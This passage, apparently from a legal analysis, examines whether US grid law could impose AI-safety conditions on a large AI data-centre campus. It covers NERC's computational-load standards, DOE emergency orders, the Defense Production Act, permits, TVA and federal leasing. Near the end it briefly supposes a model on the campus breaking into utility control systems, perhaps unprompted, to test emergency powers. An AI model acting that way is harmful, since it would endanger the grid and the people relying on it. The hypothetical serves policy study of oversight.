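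This setting is sensible for one building, but many data centers in the area had similar equipment and experienced the same dips, so they left the grid at almost the same time. Operators then had to bring the grid's voltage back down. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had much less experience with losing this much demand at once. The details of a ride-through rule also matter, because a rule that required data centers to stay connected through one dip would not have prevented this event.

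In January 2026, NERC published a second incident review, on cryptocurrency miners that reduced their demand when voltage fell. A much larger reduction followed on July 22, 2026, in Dominion's territory. Eric Meier of ERCOT puts it at roughly 3,800 MW in *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), slightly below PJM's figure, and notes that the fault had again "cleared as expected."

These events show that ordinary faults can set off very large reductions in demand, although none caused a widespread blackout. The reductions can also grow quickly, as the 2026 event was about two and a half times the size of the one two years earlier. If data centers keep clustering in the same places with the same settings, the next fault could reduce demand even more.

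NERC first tried to manage the problem through companies it already regulated. Its May 2026 alert about large computational loads required utilities and other registered companies to acknowledge it by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert did not direct data centers to do anything. A utility could ask a data center how its backup systems were set, but no NERC standard required the data center to answer.

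### FERC's order of July 16, 2026

FERC made standards for data centers mandatory work for NERC in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), its order in docket RD26-7. The order set two deadlines:

- **By December 31, 2026,** NERC must file an initial set of standards for "essential actions." FERC also expects NERC to file changes to its rules by then, so that data centers can register.
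- **By March 1, 2027,** NERC must file a plan for a second phase of standards.

NERC had already promised most of this. In a March 20 letter, it told FERC that it intended to file the first standards by the end of the year. FERC agreed with the plan but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines." *Regulatory Affairs news highlights* (2026), from the regional body ReliabilityFirst, also describes the order as matching work already under way.

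FERC based the order on disturbances that NERC had documented as well as on growth in demand, which the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) considers important. The evidence of disturbances would help defend the standards if a developer challenged them, because the standards must address a risk to the grid's operation and not merely the size of an industry.

The order was also legally easier to issue than a change to PJM's tariff under section 206, because FERC only had to consider a new standard appropriate for carrying out section 215. But FERC gave up control of the drafting. The order imposed duties on NERC, not on data centers, and did not specify which data centers NERC should cover.

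### Which data centers would have to register

NERC's first proposal, on April 1, 2026, would have created a category called "Computational Load Entity" for sites of at least 20 MW that connected at 60 kV and had more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments*. After receiving comments, NERC split the category in two. In its August 19 notice (NERC, 2026), it proposed to register a Computational Load Owner, which owns and maintains the site, and a Computational Load Operator, which runs it.

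The August draft also raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. A 30 MW data center on a 69 kV line would have had to register under the April proposal but not under the August draft. The hypothetical campus exceeds both thresholds, with ten times the minimum demand and more than twice the minimum voltage. Splitting its supply between two lines would not avoid registration, because the draft counts all the site's connections.

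On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve the two new categories (Troutman Energy Report). By then, the first standards had passed their final industry ballot and were headed to NERC's board (Patel 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The standards would apply at the same 50 MW and 100 kV thresholds (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

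The two categories leave an important gap for AI safety because they cover the companies that own and operate the site, which may not include the company that trains the models. If the AI developer at the hypothetical campus owns and runs the buildings, it would register as both owner and operator. But if it rents computing power from a cloud company that owns and runs them, the cloud company would register, and the developer would have no duties under the standards. A landlord could be an owner while knowing little about what its tenants' chips were doing.

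NERC's draft definition of a data center covers sites that mainly contain equipment for software services, cryptocurrency mining, other data center computing, or "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery." The reference to AI helps identify which sites count as data centers but does not create a duty concerning the AI itself.

### What the draft standards require

Meier summarizes the three new standards as they stood in August, before the final ballot:

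| Draft standard | Main duties of the data center's owner or operator |
|---|---|
| CLO-001, on studies and models | Cooperate with connection studies; provide data about how the site responds to disturbances; show that its computer model matches the installed equipment |
| CLO-002, on operations | Provide operating data; maintain communication with grid operators; follow their instructions |
| CLO-003, on protection and monitoring | Record how equipment behaves during a fault; establish a process for setting protective equipment |

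Most of these duties resemble ones NERC already imposes on utilities and power plants. The drafters borrowed existing language so they could finish in 2026. They left many technical details to be settled region by region.

Engineers cannot tell whether the grid will survive a fault unless they know what the data centers on it will do. CLO-001 would therefore require the hypothetical campus to explain, for example, how many dips its battery systems tolerate before they switch to backup. The campus would have to update this information at least every 13 months and whenever it made a significant change. CLO-003 would help engineers check that information, because recorders at the campus's main transformers would show what happened in a real disturbance.

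Under the drafts, planners could also demand information on the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of the computing equipment. This is the closest the drafts come to requiring a data center to disclose what it computes. The campus might have to disclose that it trains models and that its demand could fall by 200 MW when the chips pause. But planners need this information to predict the electrical load, so they could not use the provision to demand a model's test results.

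CLO-002 gives grid operators more immediate control. If a transmission line were about to overload, the operator might instruct the campus to cut its demand from 500 MW to 300 MW, and the campus would have to obey. This instruction is easier to defend than the PJM emergency plan that FERC rejected in October, because section 215 gives FERC jurisdiction over users of the system. The instruction also responds to network conditions, and does not set a retail rate or permanently rank customers by priority.

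### The missing ride-through requirement

Part (a) of the hypothetical rule would make the campus prove that it can ride through voltage dips. The August drafts did not require this, even though failures to ride through dips had prompted much of the work. CLO-001 would make the campus disclose its ride-through settings, but the campus could comply even if those settings made it disconnect too easily.

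NERC's technical groups were preparing ride-through requirements as the next step. Their draft request covers how a data center should respond to changes in voltage and frequency, and how quickly its demand should return after a fault. A related white paper recommends one national voltage requirement, adapted from ERCOT's, and a separate frequency requirement for each of the country's large synchronized grids. Meier reports that both FERC and NERC's board wanted to move quickly.

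The drafters must decide where to measure the voltage, since the level at the substation may differ from the level at the servers. They must also decide how to treat cooling equipment, which can trip even if the computers stay on. They need a fair approach to data centers that already operate or have signed connection agreements, because replacing hundreds of battery systems could be expensive. Under the request, these sites could have different duties and starting dates.

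PJM's tariff could impose ride-through requirements sooner than a NERC standard could. The Vanguard USA quotes PJM as telling FERC that the provisions would "mitigate against future incidents" like the one on July 22. If FERC accepts them and NERC later adopts a different requirement, section 215 would require PJM to keep following its tariff until FERC finds a conflict and orders a change under section 206.

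States can also set ride-through rules, as long as they do not conflict with a NERC standard. Texas could therefore keep a stricter requirement if a data center can meet both. If NERC or an affected party applied to FERC for a ruling on whether the two conflicted, FERC would have to decide within 90 days.

### The limits of "reliable operation"

Section 215 authorizes a standard for data centers only if it provides for the "reliable operation" of the bulk-power system. The statute defines this as running the system within its thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance does not cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. Uncontrolled separation means parts of the grid break away from one another. In a cascading failure, one piece of equipment fails and overloads the next.

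A ride-through standard fits this definition closely, as would limits on how quickly the campus may change its demand. NERC does not have to wait for a disaster before acting, since standards are meant to prevent disasters.

The section expressly bars NERC and FERC from using it to order the construction of new power plants or transmission lines. Section 215(i) also bars them from setting standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services," where adequacy means having enough supply. NERC therefore could not use a reliability standard to make the campus build its own power plant, however severe PJM's shortage became.

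In this exclusion, "safety" means physical safety, as it usually does in electricity law. An AI model is neither an electric facility nor an electric service, so the exclusion does not directly prohibit AI-safety duties. But that does not give NERC the power to impose them. The official would still have to show that testing a model provides for the reliable operation of the grid.

### Which security measures could qualify

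The statute's mention of cybersecurity is the best potential basis for a site-security duty. The statute includes a "cybersecurity incident" among the disturbances that can threaten reliable operation, and it allows reliability standards to require cybersecurity protection. NERC already requires utilities to classify their control systems by how much harm a failure could do to the grid and to restrict access to the important ones.

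However, the definition of an incident covers only malicious or suspicious acts that disrupt, or try to disrupt, devices and networks "essential to the reliable operation of the bulk power system," including the data and software on those devices. Something valuable is not covered merely because it is stored in a building connected to the grid.

This definition is easiest to apply to the campus's substation. If a grid operator can disconnect the campus remotely in an emergency, an intruder who took over the remote controls could disconnect 500 MW of demand without warning or prevent the operator from cutting demand when necessary. NERC could reasonably require the campus to authenticate commands, limit who can change the relay settings and report attempted break-ins. It could probably also require fences and cameras around the substation, because a physical attack can cause a sudden disturbance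 too. NERC already has a physical security standard for critical substations.

The software that schedules computing jobs is a harder case, because the developer could argue that no single campus is "essential" to the grid. PJM's operators kept the system under control in July 2026 when it lost nearly eight times the demand of a 500 MW campus. NERC could answer that losing 500 MW on top of another failure may be much more dangerous, and that one company may run several campuses with the same software. A standard would be more likely to hold up in court if it applied only where an intruder could control a very large amount of demand.

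The same test would decide which employees the standard covers. NERC might require background checks for staff who can change the campus's demand or alter its protective equipment. It would have trouble requiring them for researchers who can copy a model but cannot affect the power supply.

An audit of how the developer protects its weights would generally fail this test. Someone could steal a copy without disturbing any device that the grid needs, so the theft would not be a "cybersecurity incident" under the statute. NERC therefore could not require the developer to encrypt the weights solely to prevent theft, or to report that a spy had copied them.

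NERC may have to draw some of these distinctions soon. Meier says NERC's large-load group was referring a proposed security standard and a related white paper to a separate security working group. That work does not mean NERC plans to protect model weights.

### Why model evaluation falls outside section 215

Requiring outside evaluation before a developer releases a model is even harder to fit into section 215. The argument that a model capable of cyberattacks threatens the grid is stronger under it than under FERC's rate powers, because section 215 expressly covers cybersecurity.

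The standard's weakness is whom and what it would regulate. Section 215 limits NERC to standards "for only the bulk-power system." A cybersecurity standard requires a utility to protect its own equipment, whatever tools an attacker uses, but does not let NERC supervise every company that makes those tools.

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes reliability standards as requirements consistent with the basic engineering functions of the power system. NERC's engineers can judge how a data center responds to a fault, and the statute requires FERC to respect their expertise. They have no comparable expertise in judging whether an AI model could help design a weapon or deceive its users.

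Section 215 could support some testing where an AI system helps run the grid. If a utility wanted an AI agent in its control room to operate breakers, NERC could require the utility to test whether the agent followed instructions and handled unusual conditions safely. NERC might impose a similar duty on the hypothetical campus if an agent controlled its demand. The test would cover only the agent's work on the power system, so the developer could still release the same model to the public without showing NERC anything else about it.

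## Federal emergency orders, licences and permits

NERC can take months or years to write a reliability standard, and it enforces its standards mostly through penalties. By contrast, the Energy Secretary has issued emergency orders a day after receiving a request, and federal agencies can refuse to let a reactor or a dam operate. A government that wanted to withhold power from the hypothetical campus might prefer these powers to tariffs and standards.

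### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections between facilities, and order companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity, when the United States is at war or the Secretary finds an emergency. The listed causes of an emergency include a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating facilities, and "other causes." An order that conflicts with an environmental law expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it. A company that breaks an environmental rule to obey an order is not liable for the violation.

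Between 1977 and 2024 the Energy Department issued 21 of these orders, all for short crises such as hurricanes and extreme cold, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The department issued 61 in the following two years. Some of the recent orders are conventional. An agreement with the state limits Unit 4 of the Wagner plant in Maryland to 438 hours of burning oil a year, and by August 2026 PJM estimated that the unit had no hours left. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) describes an order that lets PJM run the unit past that limit in a grid emergency.

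The Department has also used section 202(c) to stop power plants from retiring. The best-known case is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which Consumers Energy planned to close on May 31, 2025. State regulators and MISO, the region's grid operator, had approved the closure. About a week before the plant was due to close, the Department ordered it to stay available for 90 days, and it has renewed the order ever since. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar orders for plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

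On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit vacated the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard held that section 202(c) applies when inadequate electricity supply creates a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the Department rather than by the states. The Department had relied on a NERC assessment that mentioned possible shortfalls but also projected that MISO would have enough power at the peak. The Department had also argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The court considered those risks even further from an emergency because states and grid operators deal with them through ordinary planning.

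An emergency can be foreseeable, however. The court gave the example of a deteriorating nuclear plant that might cause a serious outage in three years unless someone acted now. That could qualify as an emergency if the Department had reason to believe the state would not act in time.

The law firm Benesch, in *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), points out that the Department's own regulations had long defined an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy," and thinks the ruling could expose more than 40 orders and extensions to challenge. So far the ruling has not changed the Department's practice. Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, reports that the Department issued a seventh order for Campbell in November, which runs until February 12, 2027, and that the owner says it has spent more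 than $300 million keeping the plant open. The Department has also asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, a request that Michigan opposes. Lotshaw (2026), in *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*, reports that a coalition led by West Virginia supports the request.

### Orders that reached data centers

The Campbell orders forced a plant to keep supplying power, which is the opposite of what an AI safety order would do. Several 2026 orders came closer to the hypothetical rule because they covered data centers' backup generators.

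As Winter Storm Fern approached in January, the Department of Energy authorized ERCOT, and then PJM, to direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators. The operators could use this power only as a last resort, just before or during the stage of an emergency when utilities start cutting off customers, according to the Department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The Department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, enough to run 70 of the hypothetical campuses. Neither operator needed the backup generators that month, Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* reports.

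PJM obtained similar orders in May, June and July. In May it expected more than 40 GW of power plants to be offline for maintenance during hot weather, according to TMIA's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads*. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* directed both PJM and the "backup generation resources" to comply, so orders under section 202(c) can apply to equipment on a data center's own site. Section 202(c) also applies in Texas, where FERC's rate powers mostly do not apply.

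In its application for the May order, PJM asked the Department to let utilities disconnect data centers from the grid so that the data centers would switch to backup power automatically. This is about as close as federal practice has come to cutting off a data center. But if the hypothetical campus had enough generators, it would keep training models. The grid would gain 500 MW, and the developer would pay for the diesel. The January order for Texas exempted backup generators that served critical needs, including those at defense facilities, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026).

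The Secretary probably could not use section 202(c) to cut off the campus because its models were dangerous. The Department might argue that AI risk falls under "other causes," but the D.C. Circuit's reading leaves little room for that, since a dangerous model does not by itself create an inadequate supply of electricity. The statute also permits only actions that get electricity to people who need it, which do not include withholding it from a customer.

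In a real shortage, the Secretary would have a stronger case for ordering grid operators to move data centers onto backup power, starting with those whose developers had refused outside evaluation. But an order has to "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest," and *NAACP v. FPC* ties the public interest to the Act's purposes. Moving an evaluated campus onto backup power saves just as much electricity as moving an unevaluated one. No Secretary has used evaluation status to decide which data centers to move first, and such an order would probably fail in court.

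### Grid-security emergencies under section 215A

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015, mainly to deal with attacks on the grid. The President triggers it by identifying a grid-security emergency in writing. The definition covers cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, geomagnetic storms and physical attacks that seriously harm, or are about to seriously harm, the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means parts of the bulk-power system whose loss would damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The section also protects equipment that supplies important military sites.

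Once the President has acted, the Energy Secretary can order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore reliability. The order can bind NERC and any "owner, user, or operator" of the critical infrastructure. It expires within 15 days, but the Secretary can reissue it for further 15-day periods if the President finds that the emergency continues or the measures are still needed.

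This power suits an attack on the grid much better than section 202(c) does, because it does not require a shortage and does not limit the Secretary to measures that supply electricity. If an intruder were switching the campus's 500 MW on and off to destabilize PJM, the Secretary could plausibly order the utility to disconnect the campus. The Department has procedures for such orders but has apparently never issued one, so how they would apply to a data center is conjecture.

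As under section 215, neither the theft of model weights nor the release of a model that is good at hacking would qualify unless an attack on the grid was under way or imminent. Even then, the emergency would be the attack, and the Secretary could do only what was needed to stop it or repair the damage.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President broader powers over private industry. He can use them to promote the national defense, which the Act defines to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Three of these powers could affect a data center.

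Under the Defense Production Act, the President can require a company to fill certain orders before others. In early 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose suppliers feared it could not pay them.

**Allocation.** The President can decide how materials, services and facilities are distributed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country.

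**Information.** The President can require reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas in order to administer the Act or assess the country's industrial capacity.

To ration electricity under the Defense Production Act, the President would have to rely on the Act's general allocation power. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has designated energy as a strategic and critical material under the Act. But the provision that did so also states that the designation gives the President no new authority to allocate electricity. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs any other way without seriously disrupting that market.

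A President could make those findings in some circumstances. Suppose a war damaged several power plants, and a munitions factory near the campus needed 200 MW. An order diverting the campus's power to the factory would resemble past uses of the Act, although opponents could argue that Congress never meant the Act to cover electricity. An order cutting off the campus's power to stop it from training a dangerous model would be much more novel, because the government would not need the electricity for anything else.

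The official's best reply is that the Act lets the President allocate resources "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary to promote the national defense, and that stopping a dangerous model would promote it. Courts often give Presidents latitude on national defense, but this theory would let a President shut down almost any business by withholding its supplies, so a court would probably want a clearer statement from Congress before accepting it. A President who considered AI vital to defense could also use priorities to help the developer, by moving the campus to the front of the line for power equipment.

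The government cannot use the Act to seize the campus. Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

President Biden applied the information power to AI developers in an October 2023 executive order. The order required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected the model weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and critics argued that Congress had meant the power for studying industrial capacity, not for supervising AI.

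The Act's main powers were also set to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Trump nonetheless invoked the Act on October 22 to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. His administration evidently considers those powers still in force. He used a part of the Act that provides financial incentives, and his memo did not ration fuel. A House bill would extend the Act by five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

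### Licenses for reactors, dams and transmission lines

Emergency orders are temporary. A license can last for decades, and an agency can attach conditions before it lets anything run. The main federal permissions connected with a data center's power supply are:

| Permission | When someone needs it | Who must comply | How long it lasts | What its conditions concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear license | To build or operate a reactor | The plant's owner and operator | Up to 40 years to operate, plus renewals of up to 20 | Radiation, nuclear materials, environmental effects |
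| Hydropower license | To build or operate most non-federal dams that generate power | The dam's owner | Up to 50 years | The river and its uses, dam safety, power |
| Section 216 permit | To build a line in a federally designated corridor after state approval fails | The line's developer | No fixed term | Construction, route, environmental effects |
| Air permit | To build or run a significant source of pollution | The source's owner or operator | Up to five years for a major source's operating permit | Emissions and how to control them |

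None of these permissions applies to the hypothetical campus if it buys power from the grid, although its backup generators may need air permits. The permissions would matter more if the campus depended on a particular plant or line.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has exclusive authority over radiological safety, but states decide whether they need a nuclear plant and whether it makes economic sense. The U.S. Supreme Court established that division in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation Commission* (1983). California had barred new reactors until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working method for permanently disposing of their waste. Utilities argued that nuclear waste was a federal matter.

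The Court upheld California's ban because it accepted the state's explanation that the concern was economic. Without permanent disposal, used fuel might fill a plant's storage space and force it to shut down, leaving customers to pay for a plant they could not use. Federal law would have preempted the ban if California had imposed it because it thought reactors were unsafe.

The NRC's control over radiological safety does not give it control over everything a reactor powers. The Atomic Energy Act also requires the agency to consider the "common defense and security," but the D.C. Circuit read that phrase narrowly in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Opponents of a Florida reactor wanted its owner to show that the plant could withstand an enemy attack. The court found that Congress had been thinking mainly of matters such as keeping nuclear materials secure and available to the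 military. An official might still argue that a reactor supplying a dangerous AI project threatens the common defense and security, but if the phrase did not oblige the agency to consider an attack on the reactor itself, it is a weak basis for evaluating a customer's software.

The NRC could still concern itself with some of the campus's behavior if the campus stood beside a reactor. A sudden loss of 500 MW of demand might upset the plant's electrical systems, and large tanks of diesel nearby could be a fire hazard. The agency could require the plant's owner to address both risks, and the owner could pass the requirements on to the developer by contract. The agency could not use plant safety to justify requiring a test of whether an AI model helps people build weapons.

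Hydropower licenses allow a wider range of conditions. FERC must weigh power generation against fish, recreation, flood control and other uses of the river, and some other federal agencies can also impose conditions. In *Escondido Mutual Water Co. v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians* (1984), the Supreme Court held that FERC had to include conditions the Interior Secretary set to protect Indian reservations, but that a court could review whether they were reasonably related to that protection. A condition about AI models would be unrelated to the river. FERC would also have trouble adding one to an existing license, because the Act generally requires the licensee's consent to any change.

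Section 216 is narrower still. The Energy Department can designate a corridor where a shortage of transmission capacity harms consumers. FERC can then approve a line there if the state has no authority to approve it, rejects it or fails to act within a year. A permit lets the developer take private land for the route by eminent domain. Congress created this power in 2005, and FERC issued no permits under it in the following two decades. The power does not apply inside ERCOT. FERC must find that the line serves the public interest, but under *NAACP v. FPC* an official could not use that phrase to regulate the line's eventual customers.

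### Air permits and xAI's turbines

Data centers that cannot get enough power from the grid often burn gas on site, and the Clean Air Act regulates the resulting emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency sets national rules and approves state plans for meeting them, and state or local agencies usually issue the permits. A dispute over gas turbines near Memphis shows how much air permits can matter to an AI company.

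xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built a data center in Memphis called Colossus 2. The turbines that supply it stand about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech, alleging that they had built and run the plant without the required permits. According to the complaint, the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, almost exactly what the hypothetical campus uses. The NAACP estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

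In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that it needed no permit because its turbines would stay on flatbed trailers, which made them mobile and temporary. Judge Debra Brown rejected that view on October 30, 2026, when she refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit over the turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she found the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan. She also upheld the right of private groups to bring such suits.

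The federal government had sided with xAI. The Justice Department argued that it could end the lawsuit on its own authority and that such suits could threaten national security, noting that the Pentagon and other agencies rely on AI tools. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but refused to let it dismiss the suit. The government asked for permission to appeal on November 30, according to Setty (2026), *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*.

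The turbines have kept running. By the time of the ruling, Mississippi was allowing 69 temporary turbines without a permit, and the state agency said Brown's order did not bind it because it was not a party to the case, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The court had not yet decided whether to order an immediate halt or whether the company was liable. xAI says it will remove the temporary turbines by July 2027. It is replacing them with a 1.2 GW plant and received a permit for 41 turbines at the plant in March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026).

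If the NAACP wins an injunction over air pollution, xAI, a leading AI developer, could lose much of its electricity under federal law. It could restore the supply by obtaining permits and installing the equipment they required. A permit can limit how many hours a turbine runs or how much nitrogen oxide it emits. A regulator could not make a permit conditional on a model evaluation, because the evaluation would not reduce air pollution.

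### The hypothetical rule under the two strongest powers

Most of these powers apply to a power plant, a transmission line or a short emergency, and conditions imposed under them must serve the purpose for which Congress created them. Section 215A and the Defense Production Act come closest to regulating the developer's own conduct, so they are the most likely to support the hypothetical rule.

Suppose criminals used a model running on the campus to break into the control systems of several utilities. The President could declare a grid-security emergency, and the Secretary might order the local utility to disconnect the campus. The servers would then switch to backup generators, and the attack could continue. To stop it, the Secretary would have to order the developer to shut down the model. The Secretary's authority to do so depends on whether the developer counts as a "user" of critical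 electric infrastructure. NERC faces a similar question under section 215.

The order might be easier to challenge if nobody had told the model to attack. The statute refers to a "malicious act," and the developer could argue that software acting on its own has no malice. The government could answer that Congress cared about the danger to the grid and that the effect on a utility is the same either way. No court has considered the question.

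Even if the order survived, it would not amount to the hypothetical rule. The Secretary might require the campus to prove, before reconnecting, that it could ride through voltage dips, if failing to ride through them would make the emergency worse. He might also require better security for the systems the attackers had used. He could not make either requirement permanent, because the order's authority ends with the emergency. He would also find it very hard to justify requiring an evaluation of models that had played no part in the attack.

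The Defense Production Act's information power covers the developer's conduct more directly. A President could revive the approach of the 2023 order and require the developer to report how it protects its weights and what its safety tests have found. This would serve some of the same goals as parts (b) and (c) of the rule. But a duty to report test results would not require the developer to pass the tests, and the 2023 order did not require companies to let outsiders evaluate their models. A developer that willfully refused to report would risk a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company of its size, or the more serious penalty of up to a year in prison for those responsible.

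The President might try to combine the information and allocation powers by refusing electricity to any developer that would not report on its models. He would need to justify the refusal under the allocation power and, if he applied that power across the market, make the findings about scarcity that it requires. Even in a real shortage, he would still have to explain why a developer's refusal to report should determine who receives electricity.

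## Where the federal government sells the power or owns the land

Under the powers discussed so far, the federal government would intervene in a sale between a utility and its customer, but in some places the government sells the power itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) sells power in the Southeast, and four federal agencies sell power from dams elsewhere. The Energy and Defense Departments also own land where developers could build AI data centers.

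A regulator needs legal authority to impose conditions on companies that never agreed to them, while an owner can ask for conditions in return for something the other side wants. If the developer of the hypothetical campus refused outside evaluation of its models, a federal landlord could lease the land to someone else without proving that any tariff was unjust or unreasonable. But the developer could also turn down the offer and build on private land.

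### The Property Clause

The Property Clause in Article IV of the Constitution lets Congress dispose of federal property and make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for it. The Supreme Court applied the clause to electricity in *Ashwander v. TVA* (1936). Shareholders of an Alabama utility objected to TVA's sale of power from the federal Wilson Dam. The Court held that the electricity belonged to the United States, which could sell it much as it sells other property.

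The Court also assumed that the government may not sell its property in a way "contrived to govern the concerns reserved to the States." An official who sold a little federal power to every data center in the country just to gain control over their retail service might exceed that limit, but one who set security terms for a single large federal customer probably would not.

Congress can attach strict conditions to the use of federal property. In 1913 it let San Francisco build a dam and power lines on federal land in and around Yosemite, on the condition that the city not sell the power to a private company for resale. San Francisco later distributed the power through Pacific Gas and Electric and called the company its agent. The Supreme Court enforced the condition in 1940, even though doing so determined how a city supplied electricity to its own residents.

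In that case, Congress itself had written the condition. The Property Clause gives Congress the power over federal property, so an agency needs a statute to lease a site or sell electricity, and that statute limits the terms the agency can set. Two leasing laws give officials considerable discretion. Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, a military department can lease land it does not currently need, on terms it believes will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Under 42 U.S.C. 7256, the Energy Secretary can lease certain unneeded property on terms that promote "national security or the public interest."

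Protecting model weights from foreign spies and testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon both fit "national security" far better than "just and reasonable" electric rates. A court might read "public interest" narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *NAACP v. FPC*, but it would have more trouble excluding these subjects from "national security."

A condition can still fail if it conflicts with another statute. President Clinton tried to bar federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit struck down his order because federal labor law let employers hire permanent replacements, and the government could not use its buying power to override that law. No comparable federal statute gives AI developers a right to avoid evaluation, but if Congress passed one, federal agencies that lease out land would have to respect it.

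### TVA as both seller and regulator

TVA sells most of its power at wholesale to city-owned and cooperative utilities, which resell it to homes and businesses. It also sells directly to some large customers. Under the TVA Act of 1933, it must give preference to states, counties, cities and nonprofit cooperatives. The Act describes sales to industry as a secondary purpose, meant mainly to bring in revenue that keeps household rates low.

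The Act also lets TVA's board include any terms in its power contracts that it judges necessary or desirable for carrying out the Act's purposes, including the rates local utilities charge. TVA therefore does much of what a state commission does elsewhere. Section 201(f) exempts TVA from FERC's ordinary rate powers, so it does not need FERC to approve those rates. WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026) describes the board as TVA's regulator.

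In August 2026 the board used this freedom to create a special rate for data centers. According to WKMS, an official showed one slide about the change, and the board approved it without asking questions. The rate is about 10% higher than data centers would otherwise have paid, with an extra charge for loads above 5 MW. BPR's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026) reports that the rate took effect on October 1 and phases in over three years. TVA (2026) justified it as a way to protect homes and manufacturers from the cost of serving data centers. In 2024 FERC had rejected Basin Electric's separate rate for large loads, but TVA needed only its own board's vote.

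The board could probably add a voltage ride-through requirement just as easily, since it would protect TVA's own system. The board's authority to impose conditions about AI models is less certain. TVA's lawyers could point out that the Act's purposes include national defense. Opponents could answer that the Act connects this purpose to running federal property at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, where the government had built nitrate plants for munitions. They could also cite *NAACP v. FPC* to argue that broad words in a power statute do not let an agency pursue every national goal.

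Even so, TVA would be in a better position than FERC to set conditions. It would be setting terms for its own power sales, under a law that relies on its board's judgment, and would not need a state commission's agreement. The President nominates the board's members and the Senate confirms them, so an administration that wanted such conditions could nominate people who supported them. However, since 1959 Congress has mostly confined TVA's sales to the area it already served, so TVA could not supply the hypothetical campus in PJM.

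### How xAI got its power in Memphis

TVA's dealings with xAI show how much it matters whether a data center buys power from TVA directly or through a local utility. In 2024 xAI applied to Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, for 150 MW to power Colossus, its first Memphis data center. MLGW buys its power from TVA. According to the Memphis Flyer, TVA's policy requires its board to approve any project above 100 MW, so MLGW had to ask for permission.

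MLGW (2024) told TVA that it had studied whether its network could deliver 150 MW and would require certain upgrades if TVA approved the request. It also said that neither its board nor the city council had to vote on the request before TVA's board could act. The Memphis coalition (2024) of local and environmental groups opposed the request because of concerns about reliability, environmental review and missing local approvals.

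TVA's board approved the supply in November 2024. LPM's *TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's supercomputer* (2024) reports that Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive at the time, said TVA had an obligation to serve and could not deny MLGW's request, but could decide when and under what conditions to meet it. xAI agreed to install large batteries and to show that it could cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. xAI's power contract was with MLGW, but TVA's approval led to a condition on how xAI would run its data center.

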